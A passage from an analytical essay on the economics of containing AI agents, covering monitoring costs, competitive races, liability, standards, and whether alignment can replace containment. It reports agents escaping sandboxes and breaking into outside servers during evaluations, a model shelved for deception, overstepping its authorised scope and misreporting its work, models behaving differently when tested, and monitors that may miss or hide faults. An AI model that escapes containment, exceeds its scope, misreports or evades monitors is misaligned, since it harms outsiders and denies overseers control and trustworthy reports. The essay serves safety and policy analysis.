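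OpenAI misjudged the risk of its workloads. It considered internal use and its largest training runs the riskiest, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an evaluation. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards there to measure what the models could do. The evaluation may have seemed safe because it ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access. If so, overestimating the sandbox also led OpenAI to underestimate how much monitoring the evaluation needed.

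Srikumar and Nguyen argue that agents need monitoring as well as sandboxes, because sandboxes work only for failures that somebody has predicted. Tiers have a milder form of the same weakness, because whoever puts an agent in the light tier is predicting that it can't do much harm. That prediction can go out of date quickly. If a note-taking agent gets an email account to send its summaries, for example, it can now leak whatever people said in the meeting. It is safer to base the tier on what the agent can reach than on its job title, and to review the tier whenever the agent gets a new tool.

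Attackers who want the bank's data will prefer to hide instructions where monitoring is light, which makes the note-takers riskier than their record suggests. The bank can guard against this by applying strong monitoring to a random 5% of the note-taking. That raises the average overhead from 2.9% to 3.8%, and it lets the bank check whether the light tier is as harmless as it assumed.

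## Does competition push firms to relax containment?

A bank that monitors its loan agents closely could lose business to a rival that uses light monitoring for everything. With the figures above, the rival would save $19,000 a year on monitoring, but its agents would cause $120,000 more in expected damage. If customers and other outsiders bear more than about 84% of the extra damage, the rival still saves money overall.

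Some argue that competition erodes containment because a firm pays the whole cost of its containment, while part of the harm that containment prevents would have fallen on other people. A rival that spends less on containment can charge lower prices or release products sooner. The careful firm then has to relax its own containment or lose customers, even if both firms would earn more if both stayed careful.

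### Two firms selling the same service

Suppose firms A and B sell the same agent service, and each earns $100,000 a year before paying for containment or damage. Strong containment costs $30,000 a year and prevents all damage. Weak containment is free, but the firm's agents then cause an expected $80,000 of damage a year, and the firm pays for half of it. If only one firm has weak containment, it uses the savings to win some of the other firm's customers, who are worth $25,000 a year in profit.

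| | B has strong containment | B has weak containment |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong containment | A $70,000, B $70,000 | A $45,000, B $85,000 |
| A has weak containment | A $85,000, B $45,000 | A $60,000, B $60,000 |

A and B each earn $15,000 more with weak containment, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose weak containment and earn $60,000 each, although they could have earned $70,000 each with strong containment. Outsiders lose another $80,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

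In this example, competition leads firms to choose weak containment. If no customers would switch, each firm would choose strong containment, spending $30,000 to avoid paying for $40,000 of damage. But if firms paid for only a quarter of the damage, they would choose weak containment even without a rival. With competition, strong containment would be worthwhile only if each firm had to pay for more than $55,000, or 69%, of the damage.

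### Which costs would a firm cut?

How much a firm can save by relaxing containment depends on what makes up its costs. McKinsey estimates that tokens account for 20 to 25% of variable costs in banking customer service, so monitoring that adds 20% to the token bill raises total variable costs by only 4 to 5%. The next table compares a bank's service agent with a coding agent for every $1,000 of variable cost before monitoring. The bank's figures follow McKinsey's shares, and the coding figures are invented.

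| | Bank service agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $230 | $800 |
| Human review | $720 | $150 |
| Other | $50 | $50 |
| Monitoring, at 20% of tokens | $46 | $160 |
| Total | $1,046 | $1,160 |
| Saved by dropping the monitor | 4% | 14% |
| Saved by halving human review | 34% | 6% |

A bank under pressure from a cheaper rival would be far more tempted to employ fewer reviewers, or give them less time per case, than to switch off its monitor, which would gain it little. Customers would find the weaker review hard to notice because the records would still show a person's approval.

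A company that sells a coding agent is more tempted to cut monitoring than review. It may not pay for review at all, because its customers' programmers do the reviewing, but it does pay for monitoring unless it passes the cost on. Where tokens make up most of a firm's costs, cheaper monitoring would therefore do the most to reduce the temptation to relax containment. If the monitor added 1% to the token bill instead of 20%, dropping it would save the coding firm less than 1% of its costs.

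### Models of a race

The two firms above compete for some of each other's customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

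Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much capability matters, and when it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

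s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. These are the chances of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would benefit them. For example, if all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team cuts its safety when the second is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals.

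The model fits a race between AI laboratories better than competition between firms that use agents, since two firms that repair checkout pages can both stay in business. The model's teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to each other's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop developing at any time. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they can't see one another clearly, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. Knowing what rivals are doing can therefore make restraint easier, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

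*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, calls the performance a firm gives up when it spends on safety the "safety tax". The model has no simple formula like the one above, so the paper computes the firms' best strategies numerically under different prices for computing power.

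*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidies for safety-conscious firms don't reliably reduce the risk when those firms care only slightly more about safety than their competitors. A subsidized firm can spend the savings on improving performance instead. Cheaper containment could also fail to reduce the risk if firms respond by giving their agents more access.

The size of the danger also affects whether firms hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment and both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the hazard is low, two evenly matched firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate levels, either racing or slowing down together can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress on safety makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain.

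In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who played a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that these players lacked, but the result suggests firms in second or third place may be the most likely to relax containment.

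### Signs of pressure

Anthropic's decision to give Claude access that the company would have refused a year earlier loosely fits the argument. Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result, and that the growing loss from not deploying agents tips the calculation "heavily toward adoption, as long as products can be made safe". But it attributes the change to better safeguards and more useful agents, and a firm without rivals might have made the same choice. Competition probably increases what a firm loses by not deploying agents, because its rivals' staff become more productive with them, though Anthropic doesn't make this point.

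The clearest data on relaxed controls come from Claude Code users, most of whom have at some point switched off some or all of its permission prompts. They did so mostly for convenience rather than because of competition. Their behaviour still puts pressure on companies that sell agents, since users may leave a product for one that interrupts them less.

Competitive pressure can also improve containment. Anthropic's auto mode spares users most interruptions, and it stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A firm that competes on convenience will drop the controls that annoy customers most, which aren't always the most effective ones.

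People inside the AI companies describe this pressure themselves. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. Amodei and the signatories are well placed to know about the pressure, but they also have a reason to emphasise it because they want governments to help slow the whole industry.

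OpenAI's decision not to charge customers for its 20% monitoring overhead is harder to interpret. Competition may have kept the company from raising prices, but OpenAI still paid for the monitoring. The Next Web reports that OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030, so it is absorbing the cost while losing money. In the same article, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom says market pressure will partly determine how long the effort lasts.

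### Firms that held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition does not always override safety concerns. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done.

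OpenAI gave up a product launch, but selling the model could also have lost it business, because customers dislike agents that overstep and misreport their work. A company faces that risk even if it pays nothing for harm to outsiders. Shelving the model is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will accept delay to avoid selling a badly behaved agent, but weaker evidence that it would accept the same delay if only outsiders stood to be harmed.

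Anthropic's delay in November had less to do with any one product. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes new laws and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic had already taken. These included delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

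Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work. They could otherwise have been making its models more capable, so the company is giving up some capabilities work as well as six weeks of one training run.

The six-week delay may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

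Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose sales by releasing a product six weeks late even if research across the industry hardly slows. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

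Investors don't seem to have penalized Anthropic for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors had expected the delay to hurt Anthropic's competitive position, the price would more likely have fallen.

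Anthropic was also well placed to wait. Karpf (2026), a critic of industry self-regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead of its competitors when Amodei first called for a slowdown. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it were behind and running out of money.

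OpenAI and Anthropic also didn't slow down at the same time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, days before OpenAI announced its training pause in August. OpenAI went ahead with the pause without a matching promise from its closest rival, which the two-firm example would not predict. That example leaves out the desire to avoid a catastrophe, which both companies have said they share.

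### Making firms pay for the damage

Liability law can change a firm's choice by making it pay for harm to outsiders. In the two-firm example, raising each firm's share of the damage from 50% to 75% is enough to do this. Weak containment would then cost a firm $60,000 in damages, more than the combined $30,000 it saves and $25,000 of business it wins.

However, a firm can't pay more than it has. A start-up with $500,000 in assets would pay at most a quarter of a $2 million loss, even if the law held it fully responsible. Insurance would help if the insurer charged careless firms more. Injured people also have to find out which agent harmed them and who was responsible for it. One company may supply the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, which *Regulating AI Agents* calls a "many-hands problem".

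Political pressure can work faster than a court case. TechSpot reports that on 10 August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders threatened OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with Senate action if they didn't act on their agents' hacking. OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later. It attributed the decision to the hacking of Hugging Face and to Astra's abilities, so the threat may not have influenced the decision.

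### What customers and employees can demand

Customers can reward containment if they can see it. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race game in which firms share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed. Unsafe firms are faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but if they are found out, nobody uses their products and they earn nothing. Suppose two firms share a benefit of 100 per round, precautions cost 10, and an unsafe firm works 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each earns 40. If one skips precautions, it earns 60 unless it is found out. Ignoring any prize for finishing the race first, a firm then earns more on average by being safe only if the chance of being found out in a round is more than one in three.

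Discovery may be less likely than that, or come too late to matter. The public learned of OpenAI's hack of an Australian government website about three months after it happened. Customers also care mostly about their own losses. A bank will ask whether an agent could leak its records, but it has less reason to ask whether the developer could let a different model break into someone else's servers during a test.

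Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. The mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce, but his evidence is his own experience. It should work better for practices that outsiders can recognise, such as publishing risk reports, than for those they can't easily see, such as how much agent activity a company monitors.

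### Legal duties of human oversight

A legal duty to have people oversee agents would apply where the bank is most tempted to save money. The European Union's AI Act includes such a duty for high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has delayed the obligations for these systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many agents will fall outside these rules even then. A system is high-risk if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. It is also high-risk if certain EU product laws cover it or a product in which it is meant to be a safety component. The online shop's bug-fixing agent would probably not qualify, whatever access it had. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, and a voluntary code of practice sets out extensive measures for them to take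 against misuse and cyberattacks.

According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act's oversight rules also suit agents badly because firms buy agents to work largely without people. A firm could comply on paper by having a tired employee click "approve" hundreds of times a day. A rule requiring firms to test how many planted errors their reviewers catch would be harder to satisfy cheaply, but it would cost regulators more to enforce. The paper also warns that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need to supervise agents.

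### Common standards

If a standard requires both firms in the example to have strong containment, each earns $70,000 instead of $60,000. Firms in this position should welcome a rule that also binds their rivals, and the large laboratories have been asking for common rules. OpenAI wrote in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees.

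Large firms have another reason to favour such rules. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, like F in the cost model, so it takes up a larger share of a small competitor's spending. If documentation and audits cost $1 million a year, they account for 0.1% of the costs of a firm that spends $1 billion and 20% of the costs of one that spends $5 million. Legislators can limit this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models or the riskiest uses.

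Standards may also fail to cover what firms compete on. In late September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Each company can comply and still gain as much as before from getting ahead of its rivals.

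Gan's model shows how much this omission could matter. Three laboratories decide how much of their computing to use for making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. If a rule instead made each laboratory raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25% but did not limit its speed, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

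Gan took the assumed 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. The exact percentages therefore depend on a scenario that may be far too pessimistic, and the comparison between the two rules is more informative. Safety research takes time to reduce the danger, so in the model a slower pace gives it longer before the most dangerous systems arrive. A firm that uses finished agents to fix checkout pages faces a different problem, and a rule on containment alone might be enough for it.

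In Gan's model, one company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. Writing in Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made a related criticism of the laboratories' temporary slowdowns and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Without verification, each company has to guess whether its rivals are keeping their promises. Embedded evaluators could reduce this guessing if they reported on every company, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

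Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. But a national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. A rule on how a bank supervises its loan agents is easier to enforce, because a country can apply it to every bank that lends there, including foreign ones.

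## Is there a sound argument that containment is a dead end?

Common rules on containment do little good if containment can't keep up with the agents. According to the dead-end argument, as agents spread, adequate containment will come to cost more than the agents are worth, so companies and researchers should put their effort elsewhere. Containment is adequate if the company, and the people its agents could harm, can accept the expected loss that remains.

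A different claim is that containment will fail no matter how much is spent on it, because a capable enough agent will get past whatever its operator builds. Cost figures can't show whether this is true, since OpenAI's monitoring could use the same 20% of computing whether it caught 99% of serious misconduct or 10%.

An escape also doesn't prove that adequate containment is too expensive, since the operator may have skipped a cheap precaution. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts that an OpenAI team did nothing after noticing in late May that an agent was posting to a message board the agents had set up. In July the company rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Responding to the posts and fixing the flaw would both have been cheap compared with the investigation that followed. But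 the agents also used previously unknown flaws, and preventing that might have cost far more.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for the cost claim runs as follows:

1. Useful agents need broad access.
2. The cost of adequate containment rises faster than the value of the agents' work.
3. No technical advance will reverse this.
4. An alternative would do the job for less. The usual candidate is better-aligned models, meaning models that more reliably do what their developers and users intend.

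On present evidence, the argument that containment is a dead end isn't sound, because nobody has shown that technology can't bring the cost down or that alignment could replace containment for less. Much valuable work does need broad access, though, and for models with strong hacking abilities, the cost of containment may well exceed the value of the work for a time.

The second premise also has to be stronger than it looks, because the cost of containment must keep growing faster than the value of the work until it catches up. Suppose containment costs 5% of the value of the work today, and its cost grows by 50% a year while the value grows by 30%. At those rates, containment would take about 21 years to cost as much as the work is worth. Agents would stop paying for themselves somewhat sooner, because the firm also has to pay to run them. But some costs rise faster than the agents' work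 only for a while. In the earlier example of a monitor that rereads the history, the overhead rose from 18% to 24% as tasks got longer, but it could never pass 25%.

Even if costs keep growing faster than the value of the agents' work, this may only limit how agents are grouped. The invented fleet in the cost model has a fixed cost of $100,000, and the firm spends $100 to run each agent, $20 to contain it and $0.01 to watch each pair. If each agent's work is worth $200, the fleet makes money only between about 1,400 and 14,600 agents. With 16,000 agents in one group, the firm loses $100,000. With two separate groups of 8,000, it earns $440,000, even if it pays the fixed cost twice. The firm must, however, make sure the groups really are separate.

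### Do useful agents need broad access?

Agents often need outside tools, data and networks to finish their tasks. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, points out that this access lets them take unintended actions without leaving the sandbox. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, looked at a set of recent incidents and found that in most of them the agent had stayed inside its sandbox and used network access that it needed for its work or that someone had left open by mistake.

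In one of the coalition's cases, a personal agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation because the booking system didn't check whose it was. The agent needed access to the booking system, which supports the premise. But its user didn't need it to be able to cancel other people's bookings, and the gym could have prevented that with an ordinary check. Access left open by mistake supports the premise even less, because closing it doesn't stop the agent from doing any useful work.

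A firm can also use agents widely without giving any one of them wide access. Suppose the online shop has three systems, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of going badly wrong and doing $1 million of damage to every system it can access. One agent with access to all three systems has an expected loss of $30,000 a year. Three agents with access to one system each have the same total expected loss, but a single bad agent can do at most $1 million of damage instead of $3 million. The split also separates abilities that are dangerous only in combination. However, the agents then have to pass work to one another, and someone has to monitor what they pass.

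Developers can also give an agent more access as evidence about its behaviour accumulates. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's plan to grant its internal agents permissions step by step, based on verified behaviour. Shah and Flynn compare this to a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of pedals.

The premise therefore holds for general assistants, which lose most of their usefulness without a browser or an email account. It is much weaker for agents that fix bugs or summarise notes, and firms still use agents most for software development.

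### What the critics of sandboxing want

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green essentially answers the question in his title by saying that sandboxing each agent separately isn't enough, because the agents can still influence one another through whatever they share. In the cost model, this raises the cost of watching interactions, I(N), however little each sandbox costs. The increase may be modest if the firm can watch the shared services themselves. For example, if a thousand agents share only five services, the firm can guard those five services instead of watching 499,500 pairs of agents.

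Sandboxes also stop only failures that somebody has predicted, so Srikumar and Nguyen want monitoring as well. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict them all. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions in advance. Testing agents thoroughly enough to make up for this is too expensive for most firms that deploy them.

Anthropic, by contrast, stresses that tight containment lets a firm relax its oversight. It publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action.

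These two positions are compatible. A strict limit on the worst damage can replace many human approvals, while an automated monitor looks for unforeseen failures within that limit. The company then spends more on isolation and less on reviewers, and keeps the monitor.

Others in the industry also want a different mix. Sabin quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calling for "contained systems" with limits that people can test. She also reports that Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, is working on finer access controls combined with independent AI monitors. Braniecki warns that the best approach could change within months. None of these critics proposes giving up all three of isolation, monitoring and review. The case against relying on sandboxes alone therefore supports spending the containment budget differently, but it doesn't show that containment is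 a dead end.

### How rising capability changes the standard

Varied tasks and scarce reviewers can both increase the overhead of containment, as earlier examples showed. Rising capability is a more general reason to expect overhead to grow, because containment that was adequate for one model may not be enough for a more capable one.

A given boundary gets weaker as models get better at finding flaws in it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a security tester who suspected that GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester no longer had any doubt and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. The same machine may still contain an agent without those skills.

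Misconduct also becomes harder to recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before their release. Its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), argues that oversight matters all the more because nobody has solved alignment.

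These findings are about whether monitors work, and they affect cost only indirectly. If an agent's written reasoning becomes less informative, the firm has to rely more on probes or on longer and more expensive investigations of the agent's actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Any forecast of what adequate monitoring will cost is therefore uncertain too.

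A more capable model can do more damage when containment fails, so OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Google has written this moving standard into its plans. Shah and Flynn describe four levels of detection, which depend on how well a model can evade monitors, and three levels of prevention and response, which depend on how much harm it could do. When an agent's actions are low-risk and reversible, Google can review them later and repair any damage. When they could amount to a major cyberattack, it has to block them in real time. Each step up generally costs more, which fits Google's forecast of "increasingly costly measures". But that forecast covers only the cost of containment. For containment to be a dead end, its cost must also come to exceed the value of the agents' work, which grows as models improve.

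Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a year on a sandbox for an agent whose work is worth $200,000. The sandbox has a 0.1% chance per year of failing, which would cost $1 million, so the expected loss is $1,000. The next model does work worth $1 million, but it is ten times as likely to get out of the same sandbox and could do five times as much damage. The expected loss is now $50,000, and bringing it back to $1,000 means making failure 50 times less likely.

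| How the cost of safety grows | New cost of containment | Share of the work's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra $20,000 layer makes failure ten times less likely | $60,000 | 6% (it was 10%) |
| Halving the chance of failure doubles the total cost | $1,000,000 | 100% |

In the first row, containment becomes less of a burden even though the model is more dangerous. In the second, it costs as much as the work is worth. The real outcome could be closer to either. Extra layers multiply protection only if they fail independently, and two sandboxes that rely on the same kernel may share a flaw. In Anthropic's filters, however, a probe and a separate classifier made fairly independent errors.

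AISI's experience is one example of a higher standard that an operator could meet. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams then tightened control of internet access, set up monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how they design them. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its evaluations. It had lost weeks of work but judged the evaluations worth resuming under the stricter controls.

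For some uses, containment may already cost more than the use is worth. If one of the research workloads that OpenAI put on hold isn't worth the cost of moving to a more secure environment, containment is a dead end for that workload, though this may change when the cost of security falls.

### Could models do the security work?

The premise that no technical advance will reverse the trend is the hardest to defend, because it covers every possible advance. Its best support comes from AISI's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts. According to the report, existing methods largely work for today's systems but rely on properties that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text, and newer methods aren't yet mature enough to compensate. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight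 could get worse. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), reports that in December the institute still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Deliberate effort may still change a trend that won't reverse by itself. AISI says developers can already take steps to preserve the methods that work and invest in replacements. Costs have also fallen sharply before, most clearly for Anthropic's safety filters.

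OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, so that monitoring, alignment and security measures can scale with capability. It is already investing in using its models to continuously test the boundaries of its research environments with simulated attacks. If this works, the advances that make agents more dangerous will also improve the models that defend against them.

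It would also change how falling prices affect the overhead. Suppose a firm spends $100 on its agents, $20 on automated monitoring and $60 on people who do security work and review.

| | Overhead today | After token prices halve |
|---|---|---|
| People do $60 of the work | 80% | 140% |
| Models take over $50 of it for $10 in tokens | 40% | 50% |

Cheaper tokens lower the cost of running agents. They lower the cost of containment at nearly the same rate when models do most of the containment work, but most of that cost remains when people do it.

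The prediction has weak points. Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a sandbox has 50 exploitable flaws and the defending model has a 98% chance of finding each one, it has only a 36% chance of finding them all. But a defender can search before the agent starts, and can also remove software without knowing what is wrong with it. If removing unnecessary features leaves only 10 flaws, the chance of finding them all rises to 82%. OpenAI has done some of this by removing shared services that might be vulnerable. In the test that Schneier quotes, even an ordinary feature like a display gave the agent more to attack.

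Operators also have to trust the defending models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. A monitor could share the faults of the agent it watches, or fail to report them. They propose that independent evaluators work inside each developer and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent acting against the developer, and can themselves be trusted.

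Such evaluators add to the cost, but each further layer of monitoring needn't cost as much as the last. A monitor that can only read records and pause an agent can do much less damage than an agent that can change live systems. At worst, it misses misconduct, stops useful work or leaks what it reads. But a model that repairs sandboxes needs the power to change them, so the firm would have to contain it as carefully as any other powerful agent.

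OpenAI's prediction doesn't prove that costs will fall, and the company had just incurred "great cost and delays" to secure its own research. But the prediction describes a credible way costs could fall, and the dead-end argument is sound only if that possibility can be ruled out. Costs could also rise for some years before AI-run security catches up, in which case a firm might sensibly hold back its riskiest agents in the meantime.

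### Is alignment a substitute for containment?

Alignment could look much cheaper than containment because a developer pays for it once. Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 billion on aligning a model, and customers then spend $50 billion on running it. Monitoring all of that use at a 20% overhead would cost $10 billion, ten times as much as the extra alignment. An aligned agent would also behave well with the tools it is allowed to use, and sandboxes help least with misuse of those tools.

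The saving depends on customers being able to stop monitoring, which requires evidence that the model is safe without it. To be 95% confident that a model fails seriously in fewer than one task in a million, a firm would have to monitor about three million tasks reliably and see no serious failures. Tests before release can't easily replace this monitoring, because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as AISI's May report notes.

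A well-aligned agent can also do harm on an attacker's behalf, as Claude did in the exercise where an employee unknowingly gave it an attacker's instructions. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Better training helps against attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt to its responses, they succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model will never be 100% effective and so can't be the only protection.

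Google reaches a similar view, but starts from alignment. Flynn and Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, call alignment a primary defence and want system-level security in case it is imperfect. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Shah says the question is how to limit harm if that defence fails.

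Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought that monitoring actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones might be enough to prevent harm. Others thought developers would need stronger evidence, before deployment, that the model itself is aligned. If the second group is right, containment alone won't be adequate, but developers might still need it alongside alignment.

Alignment can lower the cost of containing a given agent. Google used a prototype monitor to review a million coding tasks, and Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or trying too eagerly to fulfil it, with no sign of hostile intent. Suppose such mistakes cause 600 of a firm's 1,000 daily alerts. If a better model makes half as many, the firm has 700 alerts to review and needs seven reviewers instead of ten.

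Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, and complements if they buy more of it. Alignment and containment can be either, depending on whether the firm changes what its agents may do. The shop's payments agent, for example, has a 5% chance per year of doing $2 million of damage, so a control that prevents 90% of the damage is worth $90,000 a year. If better alignment cuts the chance to 0.5%, the same control is worth only $9,000 a year, and the shop should buy less containment. But if the shop then trusts the agent with systems where it could do $40 million of damage, the control is worth $180,000 a year, twice as much as at the start.

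Anthropic responded in this second way when it widened Claude's access to its internal systems. As long as firms keep widening access when models improve, progress on alignment will increase the amount of containment worth buying.

Alignment research also needs containment. Developers have to run a model to find out how it behaves, including models that may turn out to be badly aligned and good at hacking. When OpenAI began moving its paused workloads into more secure environments, it put safety and alignment research first. A laboratory that cut its spending on sandboxes to pay for more alignment research could have nowhere safe to do that research.
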